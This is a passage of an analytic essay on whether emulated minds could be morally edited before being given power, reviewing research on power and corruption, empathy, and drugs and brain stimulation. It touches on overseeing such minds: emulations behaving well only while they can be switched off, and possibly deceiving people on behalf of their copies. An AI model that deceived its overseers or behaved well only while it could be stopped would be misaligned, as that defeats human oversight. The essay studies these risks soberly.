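| 3 | 4 | 78% | 47% |

In the Swiss experiment, extra followers and the extra option corrupted leaders about equally. In the later one, only the extra option made a difference. That result is fragile. It lost statistical significance when Giurge and colleagues added back 14 excluded leaders, who might have worked out who their followers were because their sessions were so small. When scoring payouts for self-interest, Giurge and colleagues also oddly rated the more equal split as more selfish than the default, a problem the simple counts avoid.

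Bendahan and colleagues explain their result with a formula for how much a leader values a choice:

U(x) = L + l·x − θ(p)·max(x − n, 0)

Here x is how much the leader takes, L is the leader's starting money and l is the gain from each unit taken. The norm n is the most that other people consider acceptable. Taking more than n carries a psychological cost of θ per unit, and by assumption θ falls as power, p, rises. Leaders break the norm when l is greater than θ(p).

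To apply the formula, an editor would have to know which explanation is true. If power changes people, θ falls as they gain power, and the editor should stop it from falling. If power only reveals them, θ was low all along, and the editor should raise it. If the situation is to blame, the problem is the size of the reward, which no edit to the mind will reduce.

The experiments cannot distinguish between these explanations. Suppose leaders feel the same guilt about breaking a norm however much they take, and only a gain of more than about 100 points outweighs it. They would turn down 50 extra points and accept 150, even if power had not changed them. The counts from Giurge and colleagues fit this explanation. With three options, 25 per cent of leaders took the 50 points. With four options, 29 per cent took the 50 and another 22 per cent took the 150. Most of the increase in selfish choices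 came from people taking the 150.

The effect of extra followers is similarly ambiguous. When the leader takes 50 points, a single follower loses 60, but three followers lose only 20 each. Leaders may have found it easier to do a little harm to several people than a lot of harm to one. Rulers often face this choice, since a decision can harm millions of people slightly. If this is the weakness, an emulation might only need to learn to add up small harms, which is closer to teaching than to editing.

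The second Swiss experiment followed leaders over time. Before anyone knew who would lead, the researchers polled all the participants on what a responsible leader should choose. About 81 per cent named the default and 3 per cent the selfish option, and the researchers announced the results. They then appointed 168 leaders, who made 15 decisions in three stages of five. Everyone began with one follower. The researchers randomly selected 72 leaders to receive two more followers in the second stage and access to the very selfish option in the third.

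Among the leaders whose power grew, the estimated chance of choosing selfishly in all five rounds of a stage rose from 20 to 25 and then 39 per cent. Among the others it stayed at about 14 per cent. Of the leaders who had originally rejected the selfish option, 19 per cent of those with growing power avoided it completely in the last two stages, compared with 47 per cent of the rest. The corruption was due to gaining power, or to the larger rewards that came with it, rather than to repeating the decision, at least over 15 rounds.

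Giurge and colleagues also tested whether power impairs moral reasoning. Before choosing a payout, their leaders judged three moral dilemmas and rated the importance of various considerations. Leaders with three followers relied less on principles such as justice and the common good, scoring about 7 points lower on a scale where the average score was 39. But they did not choose more selfish payouts. Leaders with the extra option did, though their reasoning was no worse. Giurge and colleagues found only suggestive evidence that worse reasoning leads to worse conduct. This counts somewhat against Harris's hope that better reasoning would be enough, although three written dilemmas are a narrow test of it.

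### Does good character protect people?

Bendahan and colleagues found, contrary to their expectation, that gaining power corrupted leaders who scored high on honesty in a personality test just as much as it corrupted the others. The honest leaders chose less selfishly at the start, so an emulation chosen or edited for honesty might also begin better but deteriorate at the same rate.

Katherine DeCelles and colleagues reported in *Does power corrupt or enable?* (2012) that the effect of power depends on moral identity, which is how central being fair, kind and honest is to a person's self-image. In a survey of working adults and in a laboratory experiment, people with a weak moral identity acted more selfishly when they felt powerful, and those with a strong one acted less selfishly. The researchers traced the difference to moral awareness, as feeling powerful made people with a strong moral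 identity more likely to notice that a decision had a moral side and made the others less likely to notice.

If that holds generally, an editor should strengthen moral identity, because power would then improve the ruler. The contrasting honesty result is a reason for caution. DeCelles and colleagues studied the experience of power, while Bendahan and colleagues gave leaders real power and more money for abusing it, and a strong moral identity may not prevent abuse when the reward is large enough. A fanatic can also consider himself fair and kind, so a strong moral identity doesn't guarantee good judgement about what is moral.

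The effect of power may also depend on what people associate with it. Nautilus describes research in which feeling powerful made European Americans think of words about entitlement and act more selfishly, while it made Asian Americans think of responsibility and act less selfishly. The studies induced this feeling with the kind of prompts that have replicated poorly elsewhere. But if the finding is sound, upbringing shapes how people respond to power, and long training in office might do more for an emulation than an edit.

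### Hubris syndrome

These experiments were all short, and the best-known proposal about long-serving rulers comes from biographies. In 2009 David Owen, a doctor and former British foreign secretary, and the psychiatrist Jonathan Davidson published a study of American presidents and British prime ministers over the previous hundred years. They proposed that power causes "hubris syndrome" in some leaders, a personality change that usually fades after they leave office. A diagnosis required at least three of 14 symptoms, including at least one of five that they considered unique to the syndrome. Leaders with the syndrome typically show contempt for other people's advice, believe that only history or God can judge them, and habitually say "we" instead of "I". Owen and Davidson thought that Margaret Thatcher, Tony Blair and George W. Bush had all had it.

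If the syndrome exists, testing an emulation before it took power would miss it. But the evidence for it is weak. Owen and Davidson already knew how each career had ended when they looked for symptoms, and Owen had led a party that opposed Thatcher. They did not examine the leaders, and they had no comparison group of people who had worked for as long under similar stress without much power. Age, exhaustion and a staff who stop disagreeing could each produce several of the symptoms, and the last two could also explain recovery after leaving office. The proposal reasonably describes how some leaders deteriorate, but it does not identify a brain process that an editor could change. Seven of its symptoms are also signs of narcissistic personality disorder.

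### From a laboratory game to ruling a country

Bendahan and colleagues came closest to identifying something an editor could adjust. Before their second experiment, they measured testosterone in the participants' saliva. Power corrupted leaders at every testosterone level, but more than twice as strongly in those well above the average as in those well below it. *Testosterone increases narcissism and corruption among those with power, study suggests* (Dolan, 2018) reports a later study that linked higher testosterone to a sense of entitlement and a willingness to exploit others.

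The makers of an emulation detailed enough to include hormones could lower its testosterone. However, Bendahan and colleagues measured the hormone without altering it, so people with more of it may have differed in other ways that explain the result. They cite studies in which giving people testosterone had similar effects to a naturally high level, but they did not test whether giving it changes how power affects people. They also found the interaction between testosterone and power in a single sample, in which only 72 leaders gained power. Even if lowering the hormone worked as their figures imply, power would still corrupt the emulation, but more slowly.

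These games are very different from lasting rule. The leaders in the first Swiss experiment spent about 15 minutes on it and earned between $12 and $21. In the second they earned $59 on average. The leaders in both were business students aged about 21, and nobody knew which of them had taken the money. A ruler is usually older, acts under their own name and makes decisions that affect people they will never meet. Rulers also have advisers, flatterers and enemies, which the games did not include.

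Laboratory games could either overstate or understate how much power corrupts. Anonymous students dividing an experimenter's money may be more selfish than they would be with a nation's health budget, because little is at stake and nobody will ever know what they chose. A ruler with a reputation to protect has reasons for restraint, as long as somebody can punish them for losing it. But no game can reproduce years of being obeyed. An emulation running a thousand times faster than a brain would experience a thousand years in office for every year its subjects lived through, and no human ruler has held power for even a tenth as long.

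The experiments support only the modest conclusion that people who agree in advance on how a decent leader should act will often act differently once they can profit from doing so. This is reason enough not to rely on an emulation's promises, even sincere ones. But the experiments don't show an editor which part of the mind changed, or whether any part did. To find out, the makers would have to compare one emulation's internal workings before and after it held power, and the emulation would have to believe that the power was real.

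## Which traits should be changed, and could the change make a ruler worse?

Empathy, impulse control and fairness are the obvious traits to change in a mind before giving it power. There is a good case for changing each, but simply increasing any one of them could make a ruler worse. Most cognitive enhancement aims at one more or less isolated trait, as Focquaert and Schermer (2015) point out, but good conduct depends on several traits that can conflict.

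### Empathy

People use the word "empathy" for at least three things. Emotional empathy is feeling what another person feels, cognitive empathy is understanding what they think and feel, and compassion is wanting them to do well without sharing their pain. Con men and torturers are often good at cognitive empathy, so the case for raising empathy in a ruler rests mainly on the emotional kind, which moves people to act. Psychologists have found that people are kinder to someone after imagining themselves in that person's place. A ruler nobody can punish needs some motive of this sort, especially if power makes people stop noticing those they no longer depend on.

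In the Carnegie Council talk *Against Empathy* (2016), the psychologist Paul Bloom argues against emotional empathy. He compares it to a spotlight, which lights up a few people and leaves everyone else in the dark. He cites an experiment by the psychologist Daniel Batson in which participants could move a dying girl called Sheri Summers up the waiting list for a treatment that would ease her pain, ahead of children who had waited longer and needed it more. Most refused, but when the researchers first asked another group to feel her pain, people tended to move her up. Rulers constantly make decisions like this, mostly about people they don't know.

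Empathy also favours people on one's own side. In a European study, football fans watched another man receive an electric shock. If he supported their team, their brains responded much as if they were in pain themselves. If he supported a rival, that response was weaker and areas associated with pleasure became active. Bloom and his colleagues told people an invented story in which kidnappers in Egypt or Kenya tortured and killed journalists, and asked how the American government should respond. The more empathy people had, the more aggressive the response they chose, and a ruler with an army could act on the same feeling.

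Persson and Savulescu (2017), in *The Moral Importance of Reflective Empathy*, accept that empathy is biased and insensitive to the number of people suffering, but they want to reform it. They argue, against Bloom, that when we empathise with a man who has hit his thumb with a hammer, we imagine feeling his pain rather than actually feel it, and that we can choose what to imagine. We can reason that a stranger's suffering is as bad as a friend's, and then make an effort to picture it. They also argue that compassion, which Bloom prefers, has the same biases, probably because it grows out of empathy. If so, getting rid of empathy might leave us caring about nobody.

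The two sides agree more than their titles suggest. Persson and Savulescu report that Bloom, imagining how he would genetically engineer a child, was wary of removing empathy and wanted rational deliberation to be able to direct and override it. The same goal would be sensible when editing an emulation, though much harder to achieve than strengthening empathy.

Like Inzlicht, the Stanford psychologist Jamil Zaki argues in *Empathy* that using empathy depends on motivation. He says people avoid it when it would be painful or expensive or get in the way of competing, and seek it when it feels good, brings them closer to others or makes them look good. A ruler with rivals has strong reasons to avoid it and may not need anyone's friendship, so any extra capacity for empathy might go unused.

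*Empathy at the Gates* adds that people often avoid empathy because it is hard work, and that this effort may cause its biases. An emulation's makers could reduce the effort by giving each region its own fresh copy, with time to listen to everyone there. But each copy might then side with its own region against the others.

The best evidence that empathy and impartiality can go together comes from unusually generous people. *Reasoning and empathy are not competing but complementary features of altruism* (Law, Syropoulos and colleagues, 2026) compared 176 members of the public with 119 effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with their donations, and 65 people who had given an organ to a stranger. The effective altruists reported giving away about 16 per cent of their income, the organ donors 10 per cent and the public 4 per cent. The organ donors scored higher than the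 public on concern for others, and the effective altruists scored higher on several measures of reasoning. In all three groups, people with higher empathy scores more strongly favoured helping others regardless of how close those others were to them.

These are correlations, so they don't show that raising someone's empathy would make them more impartial. The empathy score combined concern for others, awareness of one's own emotions and a lack of psychopathic traits. This mix is closer to compassion than to shared pain, so Bloom could accept the result without changing his mind.

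### Dividing aid between two groups

Suppose a governing emulation has $100 million to spend. A flood has hit a nearby town of 1,000 people, and the emulation sees their faces every day. A drought threatens 9,000 people in another country, whom it knows only as a number in a report. It would also like more computers for itself. It divides the money in proportion to the weight it gives each use, and the weight of each group is

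w = N + e·v

Here N is the number of people in thousands, e is the strength of the emulation's empathy, and v is how vividly the emulation imagines the group. N represents a calm concern that counts everyone equally. Let e be 1, v be 5 for the town and 0 for the distant group, and the weight of the computers be 10. The numbers are invented, but the pattern follows from Bloom's claim that empathy does not grow with the size of a group.

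| Emulation | Town | Distant group | Computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any edit | $24m | $36m | $40m |
| Empathy doubled | $37m | $30m | $33m |
| Empathy removed | $5m | $45m | $50m |
| Empathy partly redirected | $13m | $66m | $21m |
| Partly redirected, then doubled | $15m | $72m | $13m |

Doubling the emulation's empathy raises the total aid it gives from $60 million to $67 million, but the larger group gets $6 million less than before. Makers who looked only at the total would think the edit had worked.

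Removing empathy helps the distant group, as Bloom would expect, but the emulation also keeps more for itself. This result assumes that calm concern survives without empathy. If Persson and Savulescu are right that it wouldn't, N would shrink too, and nearly all the money would be spent on computers.

The last two rows follow their proposal. The emulation pictures one person in the distant group half as vividly as it pictures someone in the town, then multiplies by the number of people, which makes v 22.5. Once it has learned to do this, stronger empathy helps both groups, so an editor should widen an emulation's empathy before strengthening it. Persson and Savulescu similarly argue that drugs such as oxytocin might increase empathy but would not remove the need to direct it by reflection.

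### Impulse control

Impulse control is the ability to hold back an action one would reject on reflection. It includes resisting a sudden urge, waiting for a larger benefit and keeping to a decision under temptation. Bloom says that poor self-control predicts who will be violent, and that low empathy does not. His evidence concerns people who commit assaults, so it may not apply to rulers. Still, a ruler's outburst can start a war, and stronger self-control might have kept some of the Swiss leaders from taking extra money.

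Schaefer (2015), in *Direct vs. Indirect Moral Enhancement*, favours reducing weakness of will, which philosophers call akrasia, because doing so helps people do what they themselves think is right. He discusses a well-known counterexample, Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn. Huck believes he ought to turn in Jim, a runaway slave, but can't do it when the moment comes, and he considers this a moral failure. With a stronger will, he would have sent Jim back to slavery. Schaefer replies that such cases are rare, because people's considered judgements usually take more into account than their impulses do.

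That is a good reason to expect self-control to improve most people, but it is less reassuring about a single ruler. If a government of identical copies had Huck's beliefs and perfect self-control, no one in Jim's position would escape. Impulsiveness also leads bad rulers to insult allies and make mistakes that help their opponents remove them, so a patient tyrant would be harder to stop. Raising impulse control therefore makes sense only if the makers already have good reason to trust an emulation's aims.

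### Fairness

Persson and Savulescu describe a sense of fairness as both the ability to judge what is fair and the motive to correct unfairness. It would help a ruler resist favoring one sympathetic person over others, as in the Sheri Summers case, and would lead the ruler to give some weight to the claims of people who had done nothing for it.

They trace this sense to tit-for-tat, the habit of rewarding those who help us and punishing those who harm us. Punishing someone is usually risky, so ordinary people seldom do it. A ruler with a police force takes almost no risk, so a taste for punishment that is harmless in a neighbour could lead them to imprison many people. Gratitude would cause trouble too, since the emulation would owe most to its makers and might favour them.

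Anger moves people to act against injustice, so removing it could make a ruler worse. The philosopher Owen Flanagan nevertheless recommends trying to eliminate anger from our lives, advice that *empathy anger and richness of life* (2017) compares with Bloom's on empathy. The philosopher Jesse Prinz thinks anger motivates action against injustice better than empathy does, and he wants people to react to types of action, such as torture, without dwelling on particular victims. Persson and Savulescu object that people can learn to feel outrage at harmless acts, such as working on Sundays. They would keep the sense of fairness and balance sympathy for victims with some for offenders, who may have caused harm by accident or to prevent something worse. In a ruler, sympathy for offenders seems more useful to strengthen, because victims usually get some sympathy anyway.

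### Other candidates

Honesty would let an emulation's overseers believe what it told them, which would make its other faults easier to find. It would not make the emulation kind or, judging by the Swiss experiment, stop power from corrupting it. Humility might make a ruler more willing to listen, but the ruler might then defer to whichever adviser was most confident. Weakening the desire for dominance would remove one reason to seize more power, but a ruler who disliked giving orders might leave that to a subordinate who enjoyed it. Concern for strangers is missing from the aid example, and an emulation's concern would have to extend to biological people in general.

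Willingness to be corrected may be the most valuable of these traits, because it limits the damage from mistakes in all the others. But among the effective altruists whom Law and colleagues studied, those more willing to change their minds in response to evidence tended to report giving and volunteering less. The researchers suggest that careful reasoners may think harder about what else they could do with the money. A more serious problem is that an emulation that accepted every correction would accept one from a corrupt official who wanted it to be crueller. It would need some judgement about whom to listen to and what to refuse, and its makers would have to decide how much.

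### Who decides what counts as better?

In the aid example, money for the distant group counted as an improvement. Many people think a government owes more to its own citizens, and they might prefer the emulation that favoured the town. This kind of disagreement affects every trait on the list. Schaefer's doctoral thesis, *Moral Enhancement and Moral Disagreement* (2014), criticises Persson and Savulescu for defining moral enhancement as more altruism and a better sense of justice, because this definition settles in advance a question on which moral theories differ.

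Douglas tried to avoid the problem by choosing emotions that almost everyone rejects. Schaefer answers that the agreement disappears once someone has to be specific. An editor who wants to reduce aggression must decide when violence is justified, and one who wants more justice must decide whether it means giving people what they deserve or making them more equal. People also disagree about how much altruism is enough and what to do when it conflicts with fairness. Teachers can leave such questions open for pupils to debate, but an editor has to choose numerical values for particular connections.

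Schaefer's main worry is that moral enhancement could suppress dissent. Following John Stuart Mill, he argues that we can trust our moral opinions only because others are free to challenge them. Changing a whole population's motives to match the enhancer's would leave no dissenters who might show that the enhancer was wrong. He answers the objection that preventing a catastrophe matters more with Mill's example of the philosopher-emperor Marcus Aurelius, who persecuted Christians because he thought a common religion was so important to holding society together. Marcus was wise by the standards of his time, but he was wrong about this, and suppressing dissent made his mistake harder to correct.

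Schaefer directs this argument at large programmes and sets isolated cases aside, but it could also apply to editing just ten emulations. If one of them governs a country, its opinions could become policy that nobody can effectively challenge. Even a committee of its copies would provide no real dissent.

### Would indirect enhancement be enough?

Schaefer's answer is indirect enhancement, in which the makers would improve the emulation's logic and its grasp of moral concepts. They would also reduce errors such as confirmation bias, the habit of giving too much weight to evidence for what one already believes. They would strengthen its will, and might let it alter its own inclinations. The makers would need to agree on which ways of thinking are reliable, but that is easier than agreeing on what justice requires. If the emulation came to reject some of its makers' values, Schaefer would welcome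 that as a chance to correct their mistakes.

Improving people's reasoning is an attractive way to improve a society, but it depends on there being many people. Schaefer claims only that better reasoning will make people more moral by and large, and accepts that it won't work for everyone. The people it fails to improve still have to argue with everyone else, vote alongside them and obey the same laws. If the makers give great power to one emulation and it turns out to be an exception, everyone else has to live with the result.

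It is also hard to judge whether the enhancement has worked. Schaefer says that enhancers should judge success by whether the thinking has improved, because judging it by conduct would bring back their own moral views and turn the method into direct enhancement. But better thinking is not enough reason to let an emulation rule a country. If an emulation reasoned flawlessly and concluded that it should let the 9,000 people starve, its makers would rightly refuse it power.

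Reasoning also has to start from some concern for others. Bloom agrees with David Hume that knowing the right thing to do is not enough without an emotional motivation to do it. Molhoek (2021) therefore proposes raising intelligence and empathy together, so that each can correct the other. For an emulation about to receive power, a similar combination seems better than indirect enhancement alone. The makers would use indirect methods wherever they could and make direct changes only to secure enough concern for others and enough willingness to accept correction. Even this short list reflects the makers' moral views, and they should have to defend it to the people the emulation would govern.

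## Can drugs or brain stimulation make healthy people behave more morally?

To strengthen an emulation's concern for others, its makers would have to change its simulated brain. Researchers have come closest to this in healthy people by giving them a drug or passing a weak electric current through the scalp. A drug reaches the whole brain, and a current spreads beyond its target. But the trials compare these treatments with a placebo or a "sham" current that stops almost at once, and usually nobody taking part knows who got which. A good trial can therefore show that changing the brain changed what people did.

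### Citalopram and the ultimatum game

Citalopram is an antidepressant that prolongs the action of the neuromodulator serotonin by slowing its removal from synapses. Crockett, Clark and colleagues tested the drug's effect on moral judgement and behaviour in *Serotonin selectively influences moral judgment and behavior through effects on harm aversion* (2010). According to NEJM Clinician, their double-blind trial in 24 healthy volunteers compared citalopram with a placebo and with atomoxetine, which acts on noradrenaline instead.

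The volunteers first judged moral dilemmas, such as whether to push a large man off a footbridge into the path of a runaway trolley that will otherwise kill five workers. *How serotonin shapes moral judgment and behavior* (Siegel and Crockett, 2013) reports that citalopram made people less willing to approve of killing one person to save several, but only in vivid cases like this one. Almost all of the effect came from volunteers who scored high on empathy. Splitting 24 people by empathy leaves very small groups, so this difference may be due to chance. If it is real, the drug would have the least effect on a callous candidate.

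It is also unclear whether the change was an improvement. Anyone who judges actions purely by their results would say citalopram made the volunteers' judgement worse, because four more people die if nobody pushes the man.

The volunteers also played the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other, the responder, accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, neither gets anything. A purely selfish responder would accept any offer above zero, but people typically refuse offers below about 30 per cent. Citalopram made the volunteers refuse less often. *Serotonin modulates behavioral reactions to unfairness* (Crockett, Clark and colleagues, 2008) had earlier reported that 20 volunteers refused unfair offers more often when their serotonin was lowered. Neither treatment changed people's opinion of which offers were fair.

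In an invented example, a responder plays ten rounds for £10 each, and the proposers offer her £5, £4, £3, £2 and £1, twice each. Without the drug she refuses anything below £3, but with it she refuses only the £1 offers. Crockett and her colleagues found a change in the same direction.

| Over ten rounds | Without the drug | With the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Offers refused | 4 | 2 |
| Money her refusals cost the proposers | £34 | £18 |
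| Her own earnings | £24 | £28 |
| Gaps between the two players' payouts, added up | £12 | £24 |

The drug made the responder kinder if kindness is measured by harm, because she cost other people about half as much money, but less kind if it is measured by equality. She also earned more, so the change could be read as self-interest. Other people would also behave differently once they learned about the drug. A greedy proposer who used to offer £3 and keep £7 could now offer £2 and keep £8, so the next responder would get a worse deal because the first one had become more forgiving.

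Siegel and Crockett think the drug makes people care more about what happens to others. Brain scans give this some support. When volunteers with lowered serotonin refused unfair offers, they had more activity in the dorsal striatum, a region that other studies link to enjoying effective revenge. Weakening a ruler's enjoyment of revenge would be worthwhile. But lowering serotonin also dulled the brain's response to fair offers, so serotonin seems to affect both the sense of fairness and the wish to retaliate.

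A ruler usually decides disputes between other people, while a responder in the Ultimatum Game reacts to an offer made to them. *Psilocybin and MDMA reduce costly punishment in the Ultimatum Game* reports that both drugs, which also act strongly on serotonin, made people refuse fewer unfair offers. MDMA also made people more generous as proposers, but it did not significantly change their refusals when they decided on behalf of a third party. A drug that makes people more tolerant of unfair treatment may therefore have little effect on how they judge unfair treatment of others.

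### The price of a stranger's pain

The largest effect in this literature comes from an experiment with electric shocks. Crockett, Siegel and colleagues (2015), in *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm*, gave 89 healthy volunteers either 30 milligrams of citalopram or a placebo. Another 86 took either a placebo or levodopa, a standard Parkinson's drug that raises dopamine. The researchers adjusted the shocks so that each volunteer found them mildly painful. Each volunteer then made 172 choices between more money with more shocks and less money with fewer. The shocks were sometimes for the volunteer and sometimes for an anonymous stranger. The volunteers knew that a computer would pick one choice at the end and carry it out.

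The researchers fitted a formula to the choices. Leaving out a term for loss aversion, it is

V = (1 − κ)·m − κ·s

Here m is the extra money, s is the number of extra shocks, and V is how much the person prefers the option that brings both. κ measures aversion to harm, and someone with a κ of zero will accept any number of shocks for a small profit. The person has no preference between the options when V is zero, so the price of one shock is κ/(1 − κ). Each volunteer had one κ for their own pain and another for the stranger's.

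Volunteers on a placebo wanted to be paid about 44p for each shock to a stranger and 35p for each shock to themselves. On the antidepressant citalopram, the prices rose to 73p and 60p, and volunteers gave the stranger 35 fewer shocks over the whole experiment. The effect was stronger in lighter people, who got more of the drug relative to their body weight because the dose was fixed, which makes it more likely that the drug caused the effect.

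The drug did not simply make people less selfish. It raised the amount they would pay to avoid their own pain by the same proportion as the amount they would pay to spare the stranger. Crockett and her colleagues conclude that serotonin changes how people weigh unpleasant things against pleasant ones in general. An emulation with this change might be reluctant to cause any pain, even the pain of a vaccination or a tax that prevents something worse.

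Levodopa did not significantly change either price individually, but it narrowed the gap between them, and volunteers on it gave the stranger about ten more shocks than those on a placebo did. The evidence is thin (p = 0.04), and the study did not show that the two drugs affect the gap differently. Still, an editor who raised dopamine to make a ruler more energetic should check whether it had also made the ruler less considerate.

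Other trials of serotonin had mixed results. In *Effect of acute citalopram on self-referential emotional processing and social cognition*, 41 volunteers took either 20 milligrams of citalopram or a placebo and then played a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by betraying the other but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. Those on citalopram cooperated about 20 percentage points more often. The researchers had registered this prediction in advance, but the margin of error ran from 2 to 37 points, and they call their support for the theory tentative. *Tryptophan supplementation and the response to unfairness in healthy volunteers* (Cerit, Schuur and colleagues, 2015) tested six days of tryptophan, which the body uses to make serotonin. The 47 volunteers showed no significant change in the ultimatum game, and the trend ran opposite to the prediction.

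### Oxytocin and trust

In 2005 Michael Kosfeld and his colleagues reported that the hormone oxytocin makes people more trusting. *Oxytocin-Trust Link in Oxytocin-Sensitive Participants and Those Without Autistic Traits* describes the game they used. An investor sends some money to a trustee, the experimenter triples it, and the trustee decides how much to return. Investors who had inhaled an oxytocin nasal spray sent about 17 per cent more on average than those who had inhaled a placebo. The sample was 58 men.

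After the finding became famous, other researchers tried to repeat it. *Oxytocin—a social peptide?*, a review of the field, reports that six studies had failed to do so by 2015. *Failed Replication of Oxytocin Effects on Trust* (Lane, Mikolajczak and colleagues, 2015) reported two more failures with a different test, which measures trust by whether people seal an envelope containing their private information. An earlier envelope experiment had found one of the largest effects of oxytocin on any behaviour. Lane and colleagues could rule out a large effect but not a small one.

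Carolyn Declerck and her colleagues, including Ernst Fehr, the senior author of the 2005 paper, published the most careful test of whether oxytocin increases trust in 2020. They registered their methods in advance and used enough people for a better than 95 per cent chance of detecting the original effect. Oxytocin did not lead investors who had briefly met their trustees to send more money. The researchers wrote that the general claim that oxytocin increases trust "can no longer be endorsed". Another team then ran the experiment with 211 people, pooled its data with data from 321 people in Declerck's study and again found no evidence of an effect.

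In Declerck's study, oxytocin seemed to make naturally distrustful people more trusting if they had not met their partner. Vogt, Bengart and colleagues tested this in a registered trial of 359 distrustful men, reported in *Oxytocin increases trust in men low in dispositional trust*. Oxytocin increased the men's trust by about 15 per cent. Declerck and Fehr are co-authors, and it counts in their favour that they tested a hint from their own data on new people. Until an independent team repeats the trial, the best reading is that oxytocin slightly increases trust in some distrustful men.

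More trust would not necessarily make a better ruler, because a ruler who kept trusting corrupt ministers would be easy to steal from. *Trust Games and Beyond* describes an experiment in which researchers told investors, halfway through, that their trustees had kept all the money about half of the time. Investors on a placebo became more cautious, while those on oxytocin went on sending as much as before.

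Oxytocin may also strengthen loyalty to one's own side. *The Role of Oxytocin in Antisocial Personality Disorders*, a review, describes a trial by Shalvi and colleagues in which 60 men predicted coin tosses and reported their own scores, which earned money for their group. The men on oxytocin lied more and faster. In another trial in the review, of 259 people, oxytocin made self-interested players more cooperative with a partner they had met and more selfish with an anonymous one. Both trials need repeating as much as the trust study did. But if an emulation came to see its copies as its group, extra oxytocin could make it more loyal to them and more willing to deceive biological people on their behalf.

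### Fairness and honesty under electric current

Most brain stimulation experiments use transcranial direct current stimulation, which sends a weak current between electrodes on the scalp, typically for about 20 minutes. "Anodal" stimulation makes the neurons under the electrode more likely to fire. Experimenters usually target the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, which people use to plan and restrain themselves.

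In an experiment published in 2013 by Christian Ruff, Giuseppe Ugazio and Ernst Fehr, people divided money with a partner while receiving electrical stimulation to the right side of the prefrontal cortex. In some rounds the partner could punish an unfair division, and in others the partner could not. Anodal stimulation made people share more when they could be punished and less when they could not. Reversing the current had the opposite effects, and neither kind of stimulation changed what people thought was fair.

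Nobody could effectively punish a powerful emulation, so its situation would resemble the rounds without punishment. If an editor strengthened this region because people had shared more under threat, the emulation might share less once it held power. The edit would look successful before then, because the emulation's makers could still switch it off.

Ruff also studied honesty with Michel Maréchal and others in a 2017 paper. In the first experiment, 145 people rolled a die in private and reported the results, knowing which numbers would earn them money. Those who received anodal stimulation of the right prefrontal cortex cheated much less than those who received sham stimulation. In a second experiment with 156 people, the money from cheating went to somebody else, and stimulation made no difference. This limits the value of stimulation for a ruler, who may lie mostly for a party or a country.

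*Stimulating the Right Temporoparietal Junction with tDCS Decreases Deception in Moral Hypocrisy* reports a similar experiment on a region further back in the brain. In one version of a game, 74 per cent of people who received anodal stimulation deceived their partner, compared with 94 per cent of those who received a sham. In the other version, the figures were 77 and 94 per cent, which is nearly the same drop but was not statistically significant. Each group had about 30 people, too few to say whether the two versions differ.

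### Stimulation and aggression

In *Stimulation of the Prefrontal Cortex Reduces Intentions to Commit Aggression* (2018), Choy, Raine and Hamilton stimulated both sides of the prefrontal cortex in a randomised, double-blind trial. According to the review *Non-Invasive Brain Stimulation for the Modulation of Aggressive Behavior*, 81 healthy adults had one session. The next day they read two stories, one about a physical assault and one about a sexual assault, and rated how likely they would be to do the same. Those who received the real current rated themselves less likely to commit either assault and judged the sexual assault more wrong. The American Neurological Association's *Brain stimulation decreases intent to commit assault* reported that intention fell by more than 50 per cent.

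The volunteers also did a task that measured aggressive behaviour, and the two groups did not differ on it. Press coverage focused on the stories. What people say they would do in an imagined assault is weak evidence of how they would behave, particularly if they may have spent the day thinking about what the researchers wanted.

*A Meta‐Analysis of the Effects of Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation on Anger* (Denson, Choy and colleagues, 2025) combined 25 experiments that compared anodal stimulation with a sham. These included the 2018 trial and Choy, Tan and Wong's *The Effect of Multi-Session Prefrontal Cortical Stimulation on Aggression* (2023), which gave people three daily sessions. The researchers had expected stimulation to reduce anger and aggression, but on average it made little difference. The groups differed by 0.03 of a standard deviation, with a margin of error from 0.30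 in favour of stimulation to 0.24 against it.

The experiments were mostly too small to settle the matter. They averaged 46 people, and none had the 64 per group needed to detect a medium-sized effect reliably. Small studies that find an effect tend to exaggerate it, because only a large difference stands out from the noise. Denson and colleagues point out that courses of psychological therapy reduce aggression by only about 0.10 of a standard deviation, so a single session of electrical brain stimulation was unlikely to do much more.

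Results were better in some subgroups. Stimulating the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, the region Choy had targeted, reduced aggression by about half a standard deviation when nobody provoked the volunteers, but had no effect when somebody did. This difference may be due to chance, since comparing enough subgroups will turn up a few differences. If it is real, it is discouraging, because a ruler will face plenty of provocation. *Modulating Behavioural and Self-Reported Aggression with Non-Invasive Brain Stimulation* reviewed five studies of the same region, of which two found that stimulation reduced aggression and two found that it increased it.

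### Synchronised rhythms and altruism

The newest approach targets communication between brain regions. In an earlier study, Jie Hu, Arkady Konovalov and Ruff recorded people's brain waves and found that more generous people had more closely synchronised gamma waves, a fast rhythm, in the frontal and parietal regions (the parietal region lies towards the back of the head). Hu, Moisa and Ruff (2026), in *Augmentation of frontoparietal gamma-band phase coupling enhances human altruistic behavior*, tried to produce that synchrony with alternating current. They stimulated both regions in step, 72 times a second, and compared this with a slower rhythm of 12 times a second and with sham stimulation.

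The researchers analysed data from 44 students, who each made 540 choices about dividing real money with a stranger. About 312 of these set the student's interest against the stranger's. Students chose the generous option 16 per cent of the time under the fast rhythm, 15 per cent under the sham and 14 per cent under the slow rhythm. The researchers say that the method can "substantially" enhance altruism, but the gain over the sham is about one extra generous choice in a hundred. It was only just significant on a one-tailed test, which counts only evidence in the predicted direction. The researchers did not record brain activity during the stimulation, so they cannot be sure that the rhythms synchronised.

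The effect was clearest when the student was already getting less than the stranger. For example, one option might give the student 24 tokens and the stranger 74, and the other might give them 20 and 85. The second option is generous, because the student gives up four tokens, but it makes the split less equal. The stimulation therefore made people more willing to help someone who was already ahead. An editor trying to increase fairness would count this as a failure, for the same reason that citalopram looks bad on one line of the ultimatum table.

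### From one choice to a character

Most of these treatments were brief, and the researchers measured behaviour within hours or, in Choy's study, the next day. Hu and colleagues' design depends on the effect fading quickly, because each student switched between real and sham current every few minutes. An emulation's makers would want a change that lasts for years, and the few longer trials suggest that a lasting change may differ from the short-term one.

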